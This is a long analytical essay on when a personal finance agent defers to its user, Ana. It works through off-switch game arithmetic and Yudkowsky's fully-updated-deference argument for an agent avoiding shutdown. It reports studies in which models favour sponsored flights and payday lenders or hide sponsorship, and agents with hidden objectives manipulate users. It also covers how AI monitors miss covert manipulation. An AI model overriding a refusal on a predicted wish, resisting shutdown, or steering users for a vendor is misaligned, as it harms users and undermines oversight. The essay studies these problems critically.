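Finally, the reviews need fixed dates. Liang and colleagues' agent stopped asking questions once its outdated notes looked conclusive, so reviewing only when the agent reports doubt would miss errors in the entries it is most confident about. Ana can review the high-cost entries every three months and before any payment she can't reverse.

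## Whether the agent should yield when its principal disagrees

Ana and her agent can still disagree after a review. She has seen the price, the hours and the commission, and has written that she would rather finish saving for her deposit than hire a cleaner. The agent stores her answer with a new prediction that she would change her mind after a month of free Saturdays. A cleaner is available from next week, and the agent has access to her bank account.

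A second disagreement is about Ana's home insurance, which runs out at midnight on Friday. On Wednesday the agent schedules the renewal payment, and she cancels it with the note "already paid this last week". Her bank record shows that last week's payment went to her car insurer. As with the cleaner, the agent predicts that she would withdraw her objection if she thought about it. This time it can prove her mistake with the bank record, whereas no document could prove her wrong about the cleaner.

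### Four rules for a disagreement

The simplest rule is for the agent to obey. When Ana says no, it doesn't book or pay. This protects her even when the agent's model of her is wrong, which is when she most needs protecting. She can also check her bank statement to see that the agent obeyed, but she can't check a claim about what she will think next month. The drawback is that her home is uninsured on Saturday morning.

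Under another rule, the agent treats the objection as evidence about what is good for Ana and weighs it against its other evidence. The argument for this rule is that some objections reveal more than others. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch because of the toddler's limited reasoning. They add that this reason wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability. Ana can reason better than a toddler, but her note about the insurance contradicts her bank record, and a rule that ignores this will sometimes hurt her for no benefit.

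The agent could also hold off, tell Ana what it expects and why, and wait for her answer. This often takes a few seconds and can reveal a mistake by either of them. However, waiting past Friday amounts to a decision not to insure the house, and an agent that keeps asking can wear her down.

Finally, the agent could override Ana only where she has authorised it in advance, so that its authority would come from her and not from a prediction about her. People often know while calm how they will behave at a bad moment, and may want help with it. Where she has given no such authority, the agent has to obey her or ask.

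### What waiting for an answer is worth

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out when an agent that cares only about its principal's good would choose to ask. Their off-switch game has one human and one robot. The robot is considering an act that would be worth U to the human. It doesn't know U, although it has a probability for each value U might take. The human knows whether the act is good for her but can't write out her preferences in full. The robot has three options:

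- act at once, which yields U;
- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- announce the act and wait, so that the human can allow it or switch the robot off.

Under the delay-and-ask rule, the agent waits. A budgeting agent that acts at once could book the cleaner before Ana can reply, or choose a contract she can't cancel.

Write E for a probability-weighted average. Without the human's answer, the robot does best to act if the average value of the act is positive and to do nothing otherwise, which is worth max(E[U], 0). If the human objects exactly when the act would harm her, waiting is worth

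E[max(U, 0)],

because her objection turns every harmful outcome into 0 and leaves every good one alone. This is never less than max(E[U], 0). The two are equal only if the robot has already ruled out harm or ruled out benefit. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the result to a standard theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average.

Suppose the agent thinks booking the cleaner has a 0.9 probability of being worth +10 to Ana and a 0.1 probability of being worth −20, because the contract would reduce her deposit. The expected value of booking is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If Ana never errs, the expected value of waiting for her decision is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The extra 2 is the expected harm that her objection would prevent. So even an agent that is 90% sure booking would benefit her does better by asking, and has nothing to gain from bypassing her.

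### When the principal makes mistakes

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the calculation to a human who errs at any given rate. If Ana gives the wrong answer a fifth of the time, blocking some good acts and allowing some harmful ones, waiting is worth

0.9 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 20 = 7.2 − 0.4 = 6.8.

That is less than 7, so an agent that follows the arithmetic stops waiting for her. With these stakes, it stops waiting once the error rate passes 2 in 11, or about 18%. That threshold is much lower if the agent is more confident.

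| Share of Ana's answers that are wrong | Value of waiting if the agent is 90% sure | Value of waiting if it is 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.00 | 9.90 |
| 5% | 8.45 | 9.40 |
| 10% | 7.90 | 8.89 |
| 20% | 6.80 | 7.88 |
| Acting without asking | 7.00 | 9.70 |

If the agent is 99% confident, Ana would have to be right in about 98 cases out of 100 to keep her veto. If the agent is certain, any chance of error loses her the veto. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a version in which the human signals a preference and the robot estimates her wishes from the signal. It also finds that, when the human is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

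In an agent of this kind, the confidence score beside an entry therefore determines whether Ana has a veto. If her agent raises that score when it merges entries, as Shaikh and colleagues' software did, it could remove her veto without anyone deciding to. Designers can't solve this by making the agent doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches its evidence, and that extra doubt reduces its usefulness more when it has more options to choose from.

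The 20% also combines two kinds of mistake. Wrongly blocking a good cleaner lowers the value of waiting by 1.8 on average, and wrongly allowing a harmful one lowers it by 0.4. If Ana made only the second kind, waiting would still be worth 8.6. The agent's reason to bypass her therefore depends mostly on how often it thinks her refusals are mistaken. An agent raises that estimate each time it attributes a refusal to weak will or self-ignorance.

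Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. For a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they show that the advantage of waiting over its best alternative is

σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an act worth U, π′ is how steeply that probability rises as the act gets better for her, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her answers follow her interests, and the second is what it would lose if the switch went off at random. If her answers don't follow her interests, only the loss remains. In the insurance mistake, Ana's answer didn't depend on the stakes. She would have cancelled the payment whether her home was worth a little or a lot, because she believed she had already paid.

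These results concern a one-off game and describe an agent built to maximise its principal's expected good. A language model doesn't ordinarily calculate expected good before acting, though designers sometimes build such calculations into assistants, as in Gumbo's rule for when to interrupt somebody.

### After she has said no

The game compares strategies before the human has spoken, but Ana has already refused. With the same numbers, the agent would expect her to rightly refuse a harmful cleaner 8% of the time and wrongly refuse a helpful one 18% of the time, for a total of 26%. Her refusal therefore raises the probability of harm from 10% to 8/26, or about 31%, and lowers the expected value of booking from 7 to about 0.8. Because that is still above zero, an agent that treats her refusal only as evidence would book the cleaner anyway.

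If the principal refused a second time and her errors were independent, the probability of harm would rise to 64% and booking would be worth about −9, so the agent should then yield. Asking once more after a refusal and following the second answer is worth 7.92 overall, more than either acting alone or following her first answer.

The calculation has two weaknesses. First, if the agent asks again only after a refusal, it gets two chances at a yes, so the probability that Ana lets a harmful contract through rises from 20% to 36%. Second, her errors aren't independent. If the agent asks "Are you sure?" about the insurance, she will say yes, because she remembers paying. Only the bank record can change her mind. With the cleaner, the agent has already shown her the facts, so asking again adds pressure but no information. A fair version of the rule would let the agent ask again only when it has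 something new to show her, and would also let it ask again after a yes if she can't undo the act.

A refusal can also leave the agent's estimates unchanged. Suppose the agent believes that people with savings goals always balk at first, whether or not the purchase would suit them. It then considers Ana's refusal equally likely whether or not booking would harm her, so when she refuses, the probability of harm stays at 10% and booking is still worth 7.

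### Fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about its objective. With other sources, they write, the robot might disable its off switch, learn from them, and then decide. Ana's agent has many such sources, including a bank feed and her old messages.

Yudkowsky developed this into a general objection, the *Problem of fully updated deference*. Suppose an agent's goal is whatever its principal truly wants, and it is unsure what that is. When she reaches for the off switch, it can infer that its current guess is wrong and that she, who knows better, would do more for the goal without it. That gives it a reason to stop, but it would serve the goal better still by continuing to run, finding out from her what it got wrong, and then pursuing the corrected goal itself. Once it has learned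 everything worth learning, it learns nothing more from her objections and has no reason to defer. An agent that can foresee this has a reason to avoid being switched off now.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an agent that thinks people are equally likely to want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmers rush to switch it off. Guessing between the other two would be right only half the time, so letting the programmers take over seems better to the agent. Asking them for their favourite colour and then carrying on seems better still. If people want none of the three, the agent will still be wrong when it finishes learning, and nothing will be left that could correct it.

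In Ana's household, the fault could lie in how the agent learns. If it takes her silence about saving for indifference, as Yun and colleagues' model did with values people hadn't mentioned, more observation will make it surer of the wrong conclusion. Objecting to the learning method doesn't help her either. The agent would judge a new method by its current one and find the new answers worse, so by default it has the same reason to resist that change.

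One repair Yudkowsky considers is to make the agent believe that it can't learn its goal by watching people. But then people's attempts to stop it would also give it no information about the goal, so it would lose its original reason for deferring. If no possible observation could settle the agent's doubts about its goal, it would average over the possible goals and behave as though its goal were fixed.

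In an exchange published by Astral Codex Ten, Stuart Russell, one of the researchers behind the off-switch game, replied that the objection requires an agent that is certain of something false, which happens only if its designers gave the truth zero probability at the start. He also argued that continuing to observe is itself an act, so the agent would have to announce it and let people refuse, unless it were guaranteed harmless. He added that an agent whose final picture was wrong by a tenth of a percent would probably still serve people far better than they could serve themselves unaided. Yudkowsky answered that the agent stops investigating well before certainty, when further evidence no longer seems worth gathering, and that every learning rule anyone can now state would end up far from what people want. According to the article, the main disagreement is whether an agent could end up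 with a wrong model that nobody can correct.

That argument is about systems powerful enough to resist their makers, and Ana can probably still close her account, but part of it applies to weaker agents too. If a correction counts only as evidence, it will change the agent's mind less as the agent grows more confident, whether or not that confidence is justified. Russell's reply also assumes that one of the candidate descriptions of the principal's wishes is true. Ana may have no settled rate at which she would trade Saturdays for savings. Then every candidate is wrong, and an agent that narrows them down to one will be confident about a preference she doesn't have. Her objection needs to carry some weight regardless of what the agent can learn from it.

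### An agent that stops because she wants it to

One source of that force is a different design goal, corrigibility. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) says he wants AI systems that help him find out whether he built the right AI, correct any mistakes, stay informed, clarify his preferences and keep effective control of his resources. He uses the term more broadly than those who apply it only to accepting an off switch.

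The agent Christiano has in mind follows its overseer's short-term preferences, including preferences about the agent itself. When the overseer presses the off button, the agent turns off because the overseer prefers that at that moment. Its decision doesn't depend on new evidence about distant goals or on a careful balance of incentives. Christiano argues that this requires only a rough model of a person, since it is easy to predict that people want a machine to stop when they press stop and don't want it to lie to them. A rough model should also be enough for the agent to start improving it, because the agent can infer that the overseer would want the model to be more accurate.

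He contrasts this with an agent that accepts correction only because correction serves the long-term values it has inferred. If those values differ even slightly from what the overseer would conclude on reflection, the two become adversaries. He thinks such a difference is quite likely, because the agent's model of the person will inevitably be misspecified. A predicted wish, like the one about Ana's Saturdays, is this kind of inference.

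The agent therefore cancels the cleaner's booking. It may tell Ana that it expects her to change her mind, show her why, and offer a way to check, such as logging her cleaning hours for a month. It doesn't need to settle whether its forecast is right. In the insurance case, it shows her the bank line straight away, because she would want to know and finding mistakes, including those it didn't make, is part of its job. If she still says no, it doesn't make the payment.

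In *The limits of corrigibility*, Armstrong argues that "help without manipulating" is not a simple instruction. He imagines a valet whose ageing employer, a billionaire, wants to look through the family albums before dividing his money among his grandnephews. The employer doesn't have time to see every album, so the valet's choice of which photographs to put on top can change the will. Even a representative selection may not be fair, because the employer may be going senile and want to decide as he would have in his prime, while being mistaken about what he was like then. If he asks to be taught what makes a good charity, almost any lesson would fit his vague ideas, and different lessons would lead him to different conclusions. Armstrong concludes that an agent can't avoid steering someone unless it has already worked out most of what that person truly values. Forbidding specific techniques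 isn't enough, since a sufficiently persuasive agent could get the same result through an hour of pleasant conversation.

In the discussion under Armstrong's post, Christiano said he would not want an AI to choose its actions to make him value something "unbeknownst to" him, however pleasant the conversation. He proposed testing for this by asking the AI what it is trying to achieve and following up with related questions. An AI that was not behaving as he wants would have to keep up an elaborate set of lies, and he thinks the difference is large enough to detect. Wei Dai, another participant, described a case that the test would miss. An AI could honestly offer to present the arguments on both sides and answer every question truthfully, but still talk its user into a mistake because it has a biased view of which arguments matter. Dai also worried that small errors about how people want their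 values to change could accumulate. Christiano agreed that protection from this kind of drift needs separate work.

Christiano's rule gives a clear answer about Ana's booking, and the objection doesn't change it, because the agent can stop without a theory of her values. The objection does apply to everything the agent says to her afterwards. Christiano says the agent should answer to the current user, so if a summer of gentle remarks turns Ana into someone who wants a cleaner, the agent will be following his rule when it obeys the new Ana.

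### The respect owed to a choice

Moral philosophy offers a reason to yield that doesn't depend on how the agent works inside. In *Respect for what?*, Grill argues that when someone's choices, preferences and beliefs conflict, we should respect both their choices and their preferences, giving extra weight to preferences that are informed and coherent. Respecting a choice means taking yourself to have some reason to carry it out, though other reasons may outweigh it.

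On this view, choices matter in themselves because people express who they are through them, and even a choice made from ignorance or weakness of will is the person's own. Grill compares such a choice to breaking a badly placed vase. The person who knocked it over isn't to blame, but should perhaps still pick up the pieces and sympathise with the owner. Taking responsibility in this way only makes sense if the act was theirs.

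Unlike the evidence rule, Grill's account gives the agent a reason to yield that doesn't weaken as it becomes more confident about Ana, because the reason comes from the fact that she chose. In the earlier calculation, booking over her refusal was worth about 0.8 on average, so an agent that subtracted 1 for overruling her would not have booked the cleaner. But a large enough estimated benefit would still outweigh that penalty, and an agent that makes all the estimates itself could always produce one. So Grill's account doesn't require the agent to always yield.

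The insurance case resembles one from John Stuart Mill that Grill discusses. A man is about to cross an unsafe bridge, and there is no time to warn him. Mill says that anyone may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. Grill disagrees slightly and thinks the man's choice to cross still merits some respect, even if his wish to stay dry outweighs it. Ana doesn't want an uninsured house, so her choice conflicts with her informed preference, which has priority.

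Mill's exception applies only when there is no time for a warning, though, and an agent that can message Ana on Wednesday nearly always has time. It would have an argument for paying only if she couldn't be reached before midnight on Friday, and the argument would be stronger if she could still cancel the policy on Monday. The choice about the cleaner involves no outcome like falling into the river, which Mill assumes the person doesn't want. Ana might reasonably want either option, and the agent has already warned her.

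### Questions instead of steering

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, focuses more on how an agent may change somebody's mind than on who wins a disagreement. He sees a dilemma in which people may be overwhelmed by the number of decisions they face without AI help, but may drift with it into what he calls "autocomplete for life", where somebody else's priorities frame their choices. He is especially wary of nudges, which steer people by the way a choice is presented. When an AI system tailors nudges to each person, the public loses the shared experience it needs to object.

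His alternative is an agent that works like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure the student has faced the main questions about a subject and helps the student work through them without pushing the tutor's own answer. The aim is "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek word for questioning, in which a person's judgement would survive an appropriate range of further questions by the person's own standards. A judgement that would survive those questions is the person's own, no matter who raised them.

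The standard is less demanding than it sounds. Someone who has stocked the fridge with care can eat whatever is in it without further thought, because the choice would hold up under scrutiny. Someone enjoying dinner with friends has no duty to consider whether there is a better dinner elsewhere. Koralus also describes a harmless-looking prompt that goes wrong. In a hurry, he would order fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, which he would also choose after careful thought. But a large banner showing the most popular dishes makes him afraid of missing out, and he orders something he wouldn't have chosen on reflection, even though nothing on the banner is false.

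For the cleaner, Ana's agent would put its forecast aside and ask what she would do with the four hours a week, and whether it would matter if the deposit took three months longer. It would also ask questions that favour her side, such as whether sharing the cleaning differently would free her Saturdays at no cost. If she still says "no, I'd rather finish the deposit", the disagreement is over, and the agent's prediction has failed a fair test. A message saying that most households like hers have a cleaner would work the same way as the popularity banner.

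In the insurance case, the agent should tell Ana that last week's payment went to the car insurer, rather than use questions to lead her to something it already knows. Koralus's account allows this, because he holds that people keep their autonomy when ordinary perception changes their view, as when they see that it is raining.

His paper argues for a design but tests no system. He admits the main risk, which is that a manipulator can also use questions, so the questioner has to aim at the person's own equilibrium. He also says that nobody can fully settle which questions are appropriate, and that a tutor's opinion will guide what the tutor asks. An agent that expects Ana to want a cleaner will more readily ask about lost Saturdays than about the deposit. Questioning improves the conversation, but it doesn't by itself tell the agent what to do if the principal still says no.

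### Authority given in advance

The most serious argument for overriding a person's present refusal appeals to their own deeper judgement. Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* describes Mr. R., a 42-year-old man paralysed from the neck down in a riding accident. A few days later, while able to decide for himself, he asks the hospital to disconnect his ventilator. Two years earlier, thinking about such an accident, he had told his wife that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition. A junior doctor thinks that trauma has distorted his identity and that the hospital should refuse.

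Ben-Moshe calls this internal paternalism, because the standard for calling Mr. R. mistaken is what he himself would judge under better conditions. A doctor who gives a Jehovah's Witness a blood transfusion because society considers the patient's belief mistaken uses an external standard, which is harder to justify. An internal standard can come from a person's true self, meaning their stable and central values, or from an ideal self with more imagination or coherence. Evidence for the true self usually lies in the person's past, and evidence for the ideal self in their future. Ben-Moshe also tests whether the person could come to recognise the standard's authority through deliberation, or only through some non-rational conversion.

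The insurance case passes easily because Ana would recognise her mistake on reading one line. In the cleaner case, the agent appeals to a hypothetical ideal Ana, while her past statements and her standing order support her objection. Even if the agent could persuade her, that would be weak support for acting before it had done so. Ben-Moshe allows that someone may resent unwanted treatment whatever a truer version of them would prefer.

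Mr. R.'s remark to his wife was also not an authorisation. He told her what he valued, but didn't ask anyone to hold him to it if he later refused. Similarly, when Ana says "I want to save", she isn't giving her agent permission to block her when she decides to spend. She would have to give that permission explicitly and say which acts it covers.

Such a permission is hard to combine with the agent's duty to stop when she says so. Readers of Christiano's post discussed a similar problem with a "treaty AI", which enforces an agreement between two parties and therefore can't take orders from either. One suggestion was to make it answer to some kind of court. In Ana's case, the two parties are Ana when she writes the rule and Ana when she wants to get out of it. The rule does nothing if she can cancel it instantly, but she loses control of her agent if she can't cancel it at all. A compromise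 would be for a cancellation to take effect after two days, or immediately if her sister agrees.

A permission that could work for the insurance might read: "If I cancel an insurance payment and the bank record shows that the policy is unpaid, send me the record. If I haven't replied by six o'clock on the last day, pay for the shortest renewal that I can cancel." A third party can check the condition, the agent has to try to reach her first, and the purchase is small and reversible. The permission would not apply if she read the record and still refused.

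"Book anything I would thank you for later" has none of these limits. It authorises the agent to act on its own forecast of what Ana will approve of, although it looks like consent given in advance. Ana would again have an agent that can answer every objection by predicting that she will withdraw it. A vendor that earns a commission on the bookings would have good reason to put that sentence in its standard terms.

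## Detecting a vendor's interest behind a claim about a user's wishes

*AI Agents and the Law*, by Riedl and Desai, describes a user who asks an agent to find an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and chooses the $450 offer because the agent's company has a deal with the seller. The user may never learn about the $425 offer. Anyone who does can see what went wrong, because the item is the same and the price is $25 higher.

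If the agent can add that this user would, on reflection, prefer the $450 seller, the two prices no longer prove anything. An agent can justify almost any purchase with a predicted wish, because the prediction takes priority over what the person said. Ana's "I want to save" doesn't contradict a prediction that she would rather pay to keep her Saturdays free, and her objections don't refute it if the agent also expects her to withdraw them later. The vendor also decided what the agent records about her, which model interprets the records and how to train or instruct that model. An ordinary advert for a cleaner has none of these advantages, because Ana can recognise it and ignore it.

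### Speaking for someone's real self

Politics has a long history of such claims. Berlin's 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (Berlin, 1969) separated negative liberty, the area in which nobody interferes with a person, from positive liberty, being one's own master. The harmless-sounding idea of self-mastery suggests two selves, one that rules and one that needs ruling. Philosophers have identified the ruling self with reason, a person's higher nature or their "real" self. The ruled self is the person as they actually feel, speak and act.

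Berlin then shows how this picture can lead a reformer to tyranny. He grants that it is sometimes right to coerce people for a goal, such as public health, that they would pursue themselves if they were better informed. The reformer may therefore believe that he knows what others need better than they do. At most, Berlin says, this implies that they would not resist if they were as rational and wise as the reformer. But the reformer may go on to claim that, whatever they say, they already want what he is imposing, because their hidden rational will wants it. He can then ignore their actual wishes and still claim to respect their freedom.

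Berlin accepts that coercing someone for their own good may sometimes benefit them and even widen their liberty. But he calls it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what a person would choose if they were different with what they actually choose. Claiming that people have really consented lets a reformer avoid the justification he would owe if he admitted to overruling them.

Ana's agent could make the same switch in its records. In May it writes, "on reflection, Ana would rather pay". In June it shortens this to "Ana prefers to pay" in a routine summary. When she disputes the charge in July, the vendor replies that the agent booked the cleaner in line with her preferences. The agent's prediction has become a record of consent, although no single step looks like a lie. An auditor can look for this by checking whether "would" has disappeared between versions of an entry.

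Berlin wrote mainly about states and political movements, and only part of his argument applies to companies. He defines coercion as deliberate interference by other people with what someone could otherwise do. Spending Ana's money against her instructions fits that definition, but putting the cleaner first in a list doesn't. A better fit for the list is Berlin's claim, drawn from Kant, that manipulating people towards goals they may not see, or deceiving them for their own benefit, treats them as objects without wills of their own. The reformer in his argument claims to act in the other person's interest and may believe it, whereas a vendor can profit from a claim about Ana's real self without believing it.

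A company also has an advantage over the governments Berlin feared, because its personal agent can write a different real self for each customer, while a government announces the same true will to everybody. Customers then lack the shared experience that Koralus thinks the public needs in order to object. They may also welcome the attention, since a personal agent's main selling point is that it understands its user's interests. In a 1962 television interview, printed on the *Two Concepts of Liberty* page of his online archive, Berlin said that people who mainly want to govern themselves may not mind how much others pry into their lives, provided that those in charge understand their interests.

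### Can a personal adviser dominate its user?

Some philosophers think that unaccountable power in itself threatens liberty. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies this "republican" idea of liberty to the algorithms behind digital advertising and social media. It argues that these algorithms can subconsciously influence the thought and behaviour of people who have little power over them. On this view, Ana could have a complaint even if her agent had always served her well, because it would continue to do so only as long as the vendor chose.

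Queloz (2025), in *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas*, made a related objection to Lang's personalised advisers. He drew on the political theorist Judith Shklar, who put preventing the worst evils ahead of achieving the greatest good, and the evil he wanted to prevent was an adviser manipulating its user under unequal power. Lang's safeguard was co-reasoning, but Queloz replied that owing each other reasons doesn't give the two sides equal power. If the two disagree about what the user values, the adviser can cite 132 earlier occasions on which the user felt differently, and the user would find it hard to resist even if it were wrong.

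Queloz also warned that personalisation can turn injustices into private projects of self-improvement. If Ana is short of time because her employer keeps changing her shifts, an agent that finds her a cleaner does nothing about the shifts. He proposed that preventing domination should take priority, that the public should be able to contest the norms an adviser works by, and that designers should recognise that some civic burdens should not be personalised.

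Lang (2026) answered in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* that his design gives third parties almost no way to influence the adviser. Once paired with a user, the adviser takes in data only from that user. Outsiders can influence it only through the basic commitments its builders must supply, such as its rules of logic, standards of evidence and theory of how values change. Lang accepts that the 132 occasions would be hard to resist, and thinks they should be. He reasons that it would be reasonable to take the same evidence seriously if 30 friends and relatives offered it, or if the user found the same pattern in an old journal.

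Those comparisons leave out who selects the evidence. The user can read the whole journal, and the friends presumably don't earn a commission, but an adviser picks its 132 occasions from a much larger store. If another 300 suggest the opposite, the user may hear about them only if the adviser mentions them. Lang's reply is strongest where the user can search the same store and count the occasions on each side.

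Lang also treats getting companies to comply as a separate matter, and admits that it is hard to verify that an adviser isn't "a Trojan horse for third-party values". He agrees that non-domination should come first and that the public should be able to contest an adviser's norms, but he has doubts about how far democratic control should reach. He rejects building civic beliefs into an adviser whose user doesn't hold them. Most of the remaining disagreement is about whether to judge the design or the companies likely to build it. Lang's defence doesn't cover Ana's agent in any case, because the agent's list of partners who pay commission is an input that didn't come from her.

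### Where a commission can enter

The vendor's interest can enter through the model's training. If the vendor rewards completed bookings, the model will get better at whatever leads to bookings, which may include describing customers as wanting to book, even if no one asks for that. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, warn that covert steering can emerge unintentionally when developers train models on human feedback. They cite a finding that a model may respond properly in most cases while steering users who seem vulnerable.

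The vendor can also write instructions that take priority over the user's. These usually sit in a system prompt, which the model receives before the conversation and the user normally can't see. Srivastav and colleagues cite reports of mental health apps that were prompted to promote drug sales without telling users that this was advertising. A subtler instruction, such as "Remember that busy people value their time", would favour Ana's cleaner without naming it.

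Bias can also come from the list of options, because another program often decides which offers the model sees and in what order. In Riedl and Desai's example, if that program removed the $425 offer, even an unbiased model would recommend the $450 one.

Memory is harder to inspect. Shaikh and colleagues' decay formula lowers a statement's weight in searches as the statement ages, at a rate set by a score, α. Suppose a vendor set α at 0.02 for statements about convenience and 0.1 for statements about saving. After 30 days, "wants her Saturdays back" would keep 30% of its weight and "wants to save" would keep about 0.25%, though both would still appear on Ana's memory page.

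Finally, the vendor chooses the defaults. A free trial may become a contract unless Ana cancels it, or the agent may be allowed to act on predicted wishes until she finds the setting that turns this off. Repeated prompts can have a similar effect. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes websites that keep asking people to share their information, with only "accept" or "remind me later" as options, until they give in.

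### Advertising and shopping agents in 2026

Vendors already have such interests. Wu and colleagues report that OpenAI has started including advertisements in ChatGPT. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) write in *Designing Loyalty* that OpenAI, Meta and Amazon are among the companies that have built their own agents into browsers and apps since early 2025.

Genasci Smith and colleagues discuss Amazon in most detail. In April 2025 it introduced Buy for Me, an agent that buys products from other companies' websites without the shopper leaving the Amazon app. In May 2026 it merged Buy for Me into Alexa for Shopping, which uses a person's shopping history, preferences and audio data to recommend and buy products. They say Amazon doesn't tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against alternatives, or whether its recommendations put the user, Amazon's margins or its advertisers first.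 They describe an incentive to steer shoppers but don't claim to have caught the agent doing it. Outsiders can't see how such a product ranks paid options, so the best evidence comes from experiments on the models.

### Sponsored flights and payday loans

Wu and colleagues tested 23 models from seven families, using seven scenarios in which serving the company means serving the user badly. The model could:

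- recommend a dearer sponsored product over an equivalent one;
- interrupt a purchase to suggest a sponsored alternative;
- praise the sponsored product with lies or flowery language;
- hide the sponsorship;
- hide a flaw in the sponsored product;
- send the user to a paid service for a task it could do itself;
- recommend a service likely to harm the user.

In the main experiment, each model acted as a booking assistant for a company that earned commission from certain airlines. Its instructions encouraged it to favour those airlines but didn't require it to. A customer asked for a recommendation, and the model could suggest either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. The researchers picked the sponsoring airlines at random in each trial, so that a model's bias toward a brand couldn't explain the results. Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight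 more than half the time.

Two later experiments tested how often models would recommend a sponsor. In one, models got a maths problem they could solve themselves and could also mention a sponsored study service. In the other, a customer in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the sponsors were payday lenders. The table shows how often four of the models recommended the sponsor.

| Model | Dearer sponsored flight | Study service, after solving the problem | Payday lender |
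|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 47% | over 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 0% | over 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 39% | over 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 25% | 0–1% |

The payday loan experiment is closest to Ana's case. The models were instructed to promote the lenders only when "doing so is necessary for the user's benefit". Nine of the ten models still recommended them most of the time. The condition left the models to judge what was good for the customer, and they judged in the sponsor's favour. Ana's vendor could write the same condition about cleaners and then truthfully say that it had told its agent to put the customer first.

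The user model also affected how often models recommended the more expensive flight. On average, they recommended it 64.1% of the time to customers whose messages suggested a privileged background and 48.6% of the time to those who seemed disadvantaged. Models still recommended it to customers who couldn't afford it, on average in 21.4% of trials when the customer could afford only the cheaper flight and 31.5% when the customer could afford neither.

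Models could usually favor a sponsor without lying. In another experiment, customers asked for a particular flight that wasn't sponsored, and the researchers found no false claims about price, duration or stopovers. But the researchers had assigned sponsors at random, so an even-handed assistant should describe the sponsored flight as better at most half of the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in about 95% of the cases where it mentioned the flight, and Qwen-3 Next in 66%. When models mentioned a sponsored flight, they left out the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus resisted commissions fairly well and had the best overall results in the table, but it left out the sponsorship at least 95% of the time.

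An instruction to act only in the customer's interest helped with many models, but often didn't fully solve the problem. Even with it, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. Wu and colleagues also tested commissions of 1%, 10% and 20% of the price. Models adjusted more consistently to what a flight would cost the customer than to what it would earn the company. This suggests that an auditor will learn more by changing who pays the commission than by changing its size.

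The figures describe particular models, and newer ones may behave differently. Wu and colleagues influenced the models only through prompts, but a vendor could also use training. They didn't test agents with long-term memory. The flights differed mainly in price, whereas whether to pay for free Saturdays is a much less clear-cut question, so a commission could more easily affect the answer unnoticed.

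### How rarely people notice

Ana is unlikely to spot the influence in conversation. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial in which 233 people considered hypothetical decisions about money or emotional problems. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, which in the money scenarios included excessive purchases and products that create dependence. People rated the options before and after talking to an AI agent. One agent aimed to benefit them, another had a hidden objective, and a third had both a hidden objective and a set of established psychological tactics.

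In the money scenarios, people moved towards a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the manipulative agent, 59.6% with the one that also had tactics and 28.3% with the neutral one. The abstract gives different figures for two of these, 62.3% and 35.8%, but the gap is large either way. In the emotional scenarios, the rates were 42.3%, 41.5% and 12.8%. The tactics made no detectable difference to these rates. A hidden objective was enough to shift people's choices, so a vendor wouldn't need an expert in persuasion.

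In the money scenarios, 86.8% of people who talked to the manipulative agent still found it helpful, as did 78.9% of those whose agent also had tactics, compared with 97.5% for the neutral agent. Only 13.2% and 28.9% of the two manipulated groups mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, though the researchers hadn't asked about this directly, so more may have suspected one. Participants also weren't risking their own money, and a cleaner is not a harmful product. But if people rate an agent as helpful while it is working against them, a vendor can't use high satisfaction scores as evidence that its predictions about Ana are honest.

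### Why reading the messages isn't enough

An auditor could ask another AI system to read the agent's messages and flag any hidden sales pitch. Srivastav and colleagues tested this approach. They defined ten kinds of "hidden intention". One is commercial manipulation, which includes recommending affiliated products, adding decoy options and placing products in neutral content. They had language models answer 4,000 prompts, induced the manipulation in half of the answers, and asked other models to find it.

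When told which kind of manipulation to look for, GPT-4.1 missed 12% of cases and wrongly flagged 10% of innocent answers. When asked only to look for manipulation in general, it had rates of about 20% for both. Given the same general request, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 missed 52% of cases, while Claude Opus 4 missed 2% but wrongly flagged 66% of innocent answers. GPT-5.4, a newer model, raised fewer false alarms than GPT-4.1 but missed more manipulation.

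The results get much worse when manipulation is rare. If π is the share of messages that contain it, TPR the share of these that the judge catches and FPR the share of innocent messages it wrongly flags, the proportion of flags that are correct is

TPR · π / (TPR · π + FPR · (1 − π)).

If 10 of 1,000 messages from Ana's agent contained a covert pitch, a judge with GPT-4.1's better rates (0.88 detection, 0.10 false positives) would flag about 9 of them and 99 of the others, so only about 8% of its flags would be correct. The test that produced those rates was also easy, because each manipulation was overt and confined to a single answer.

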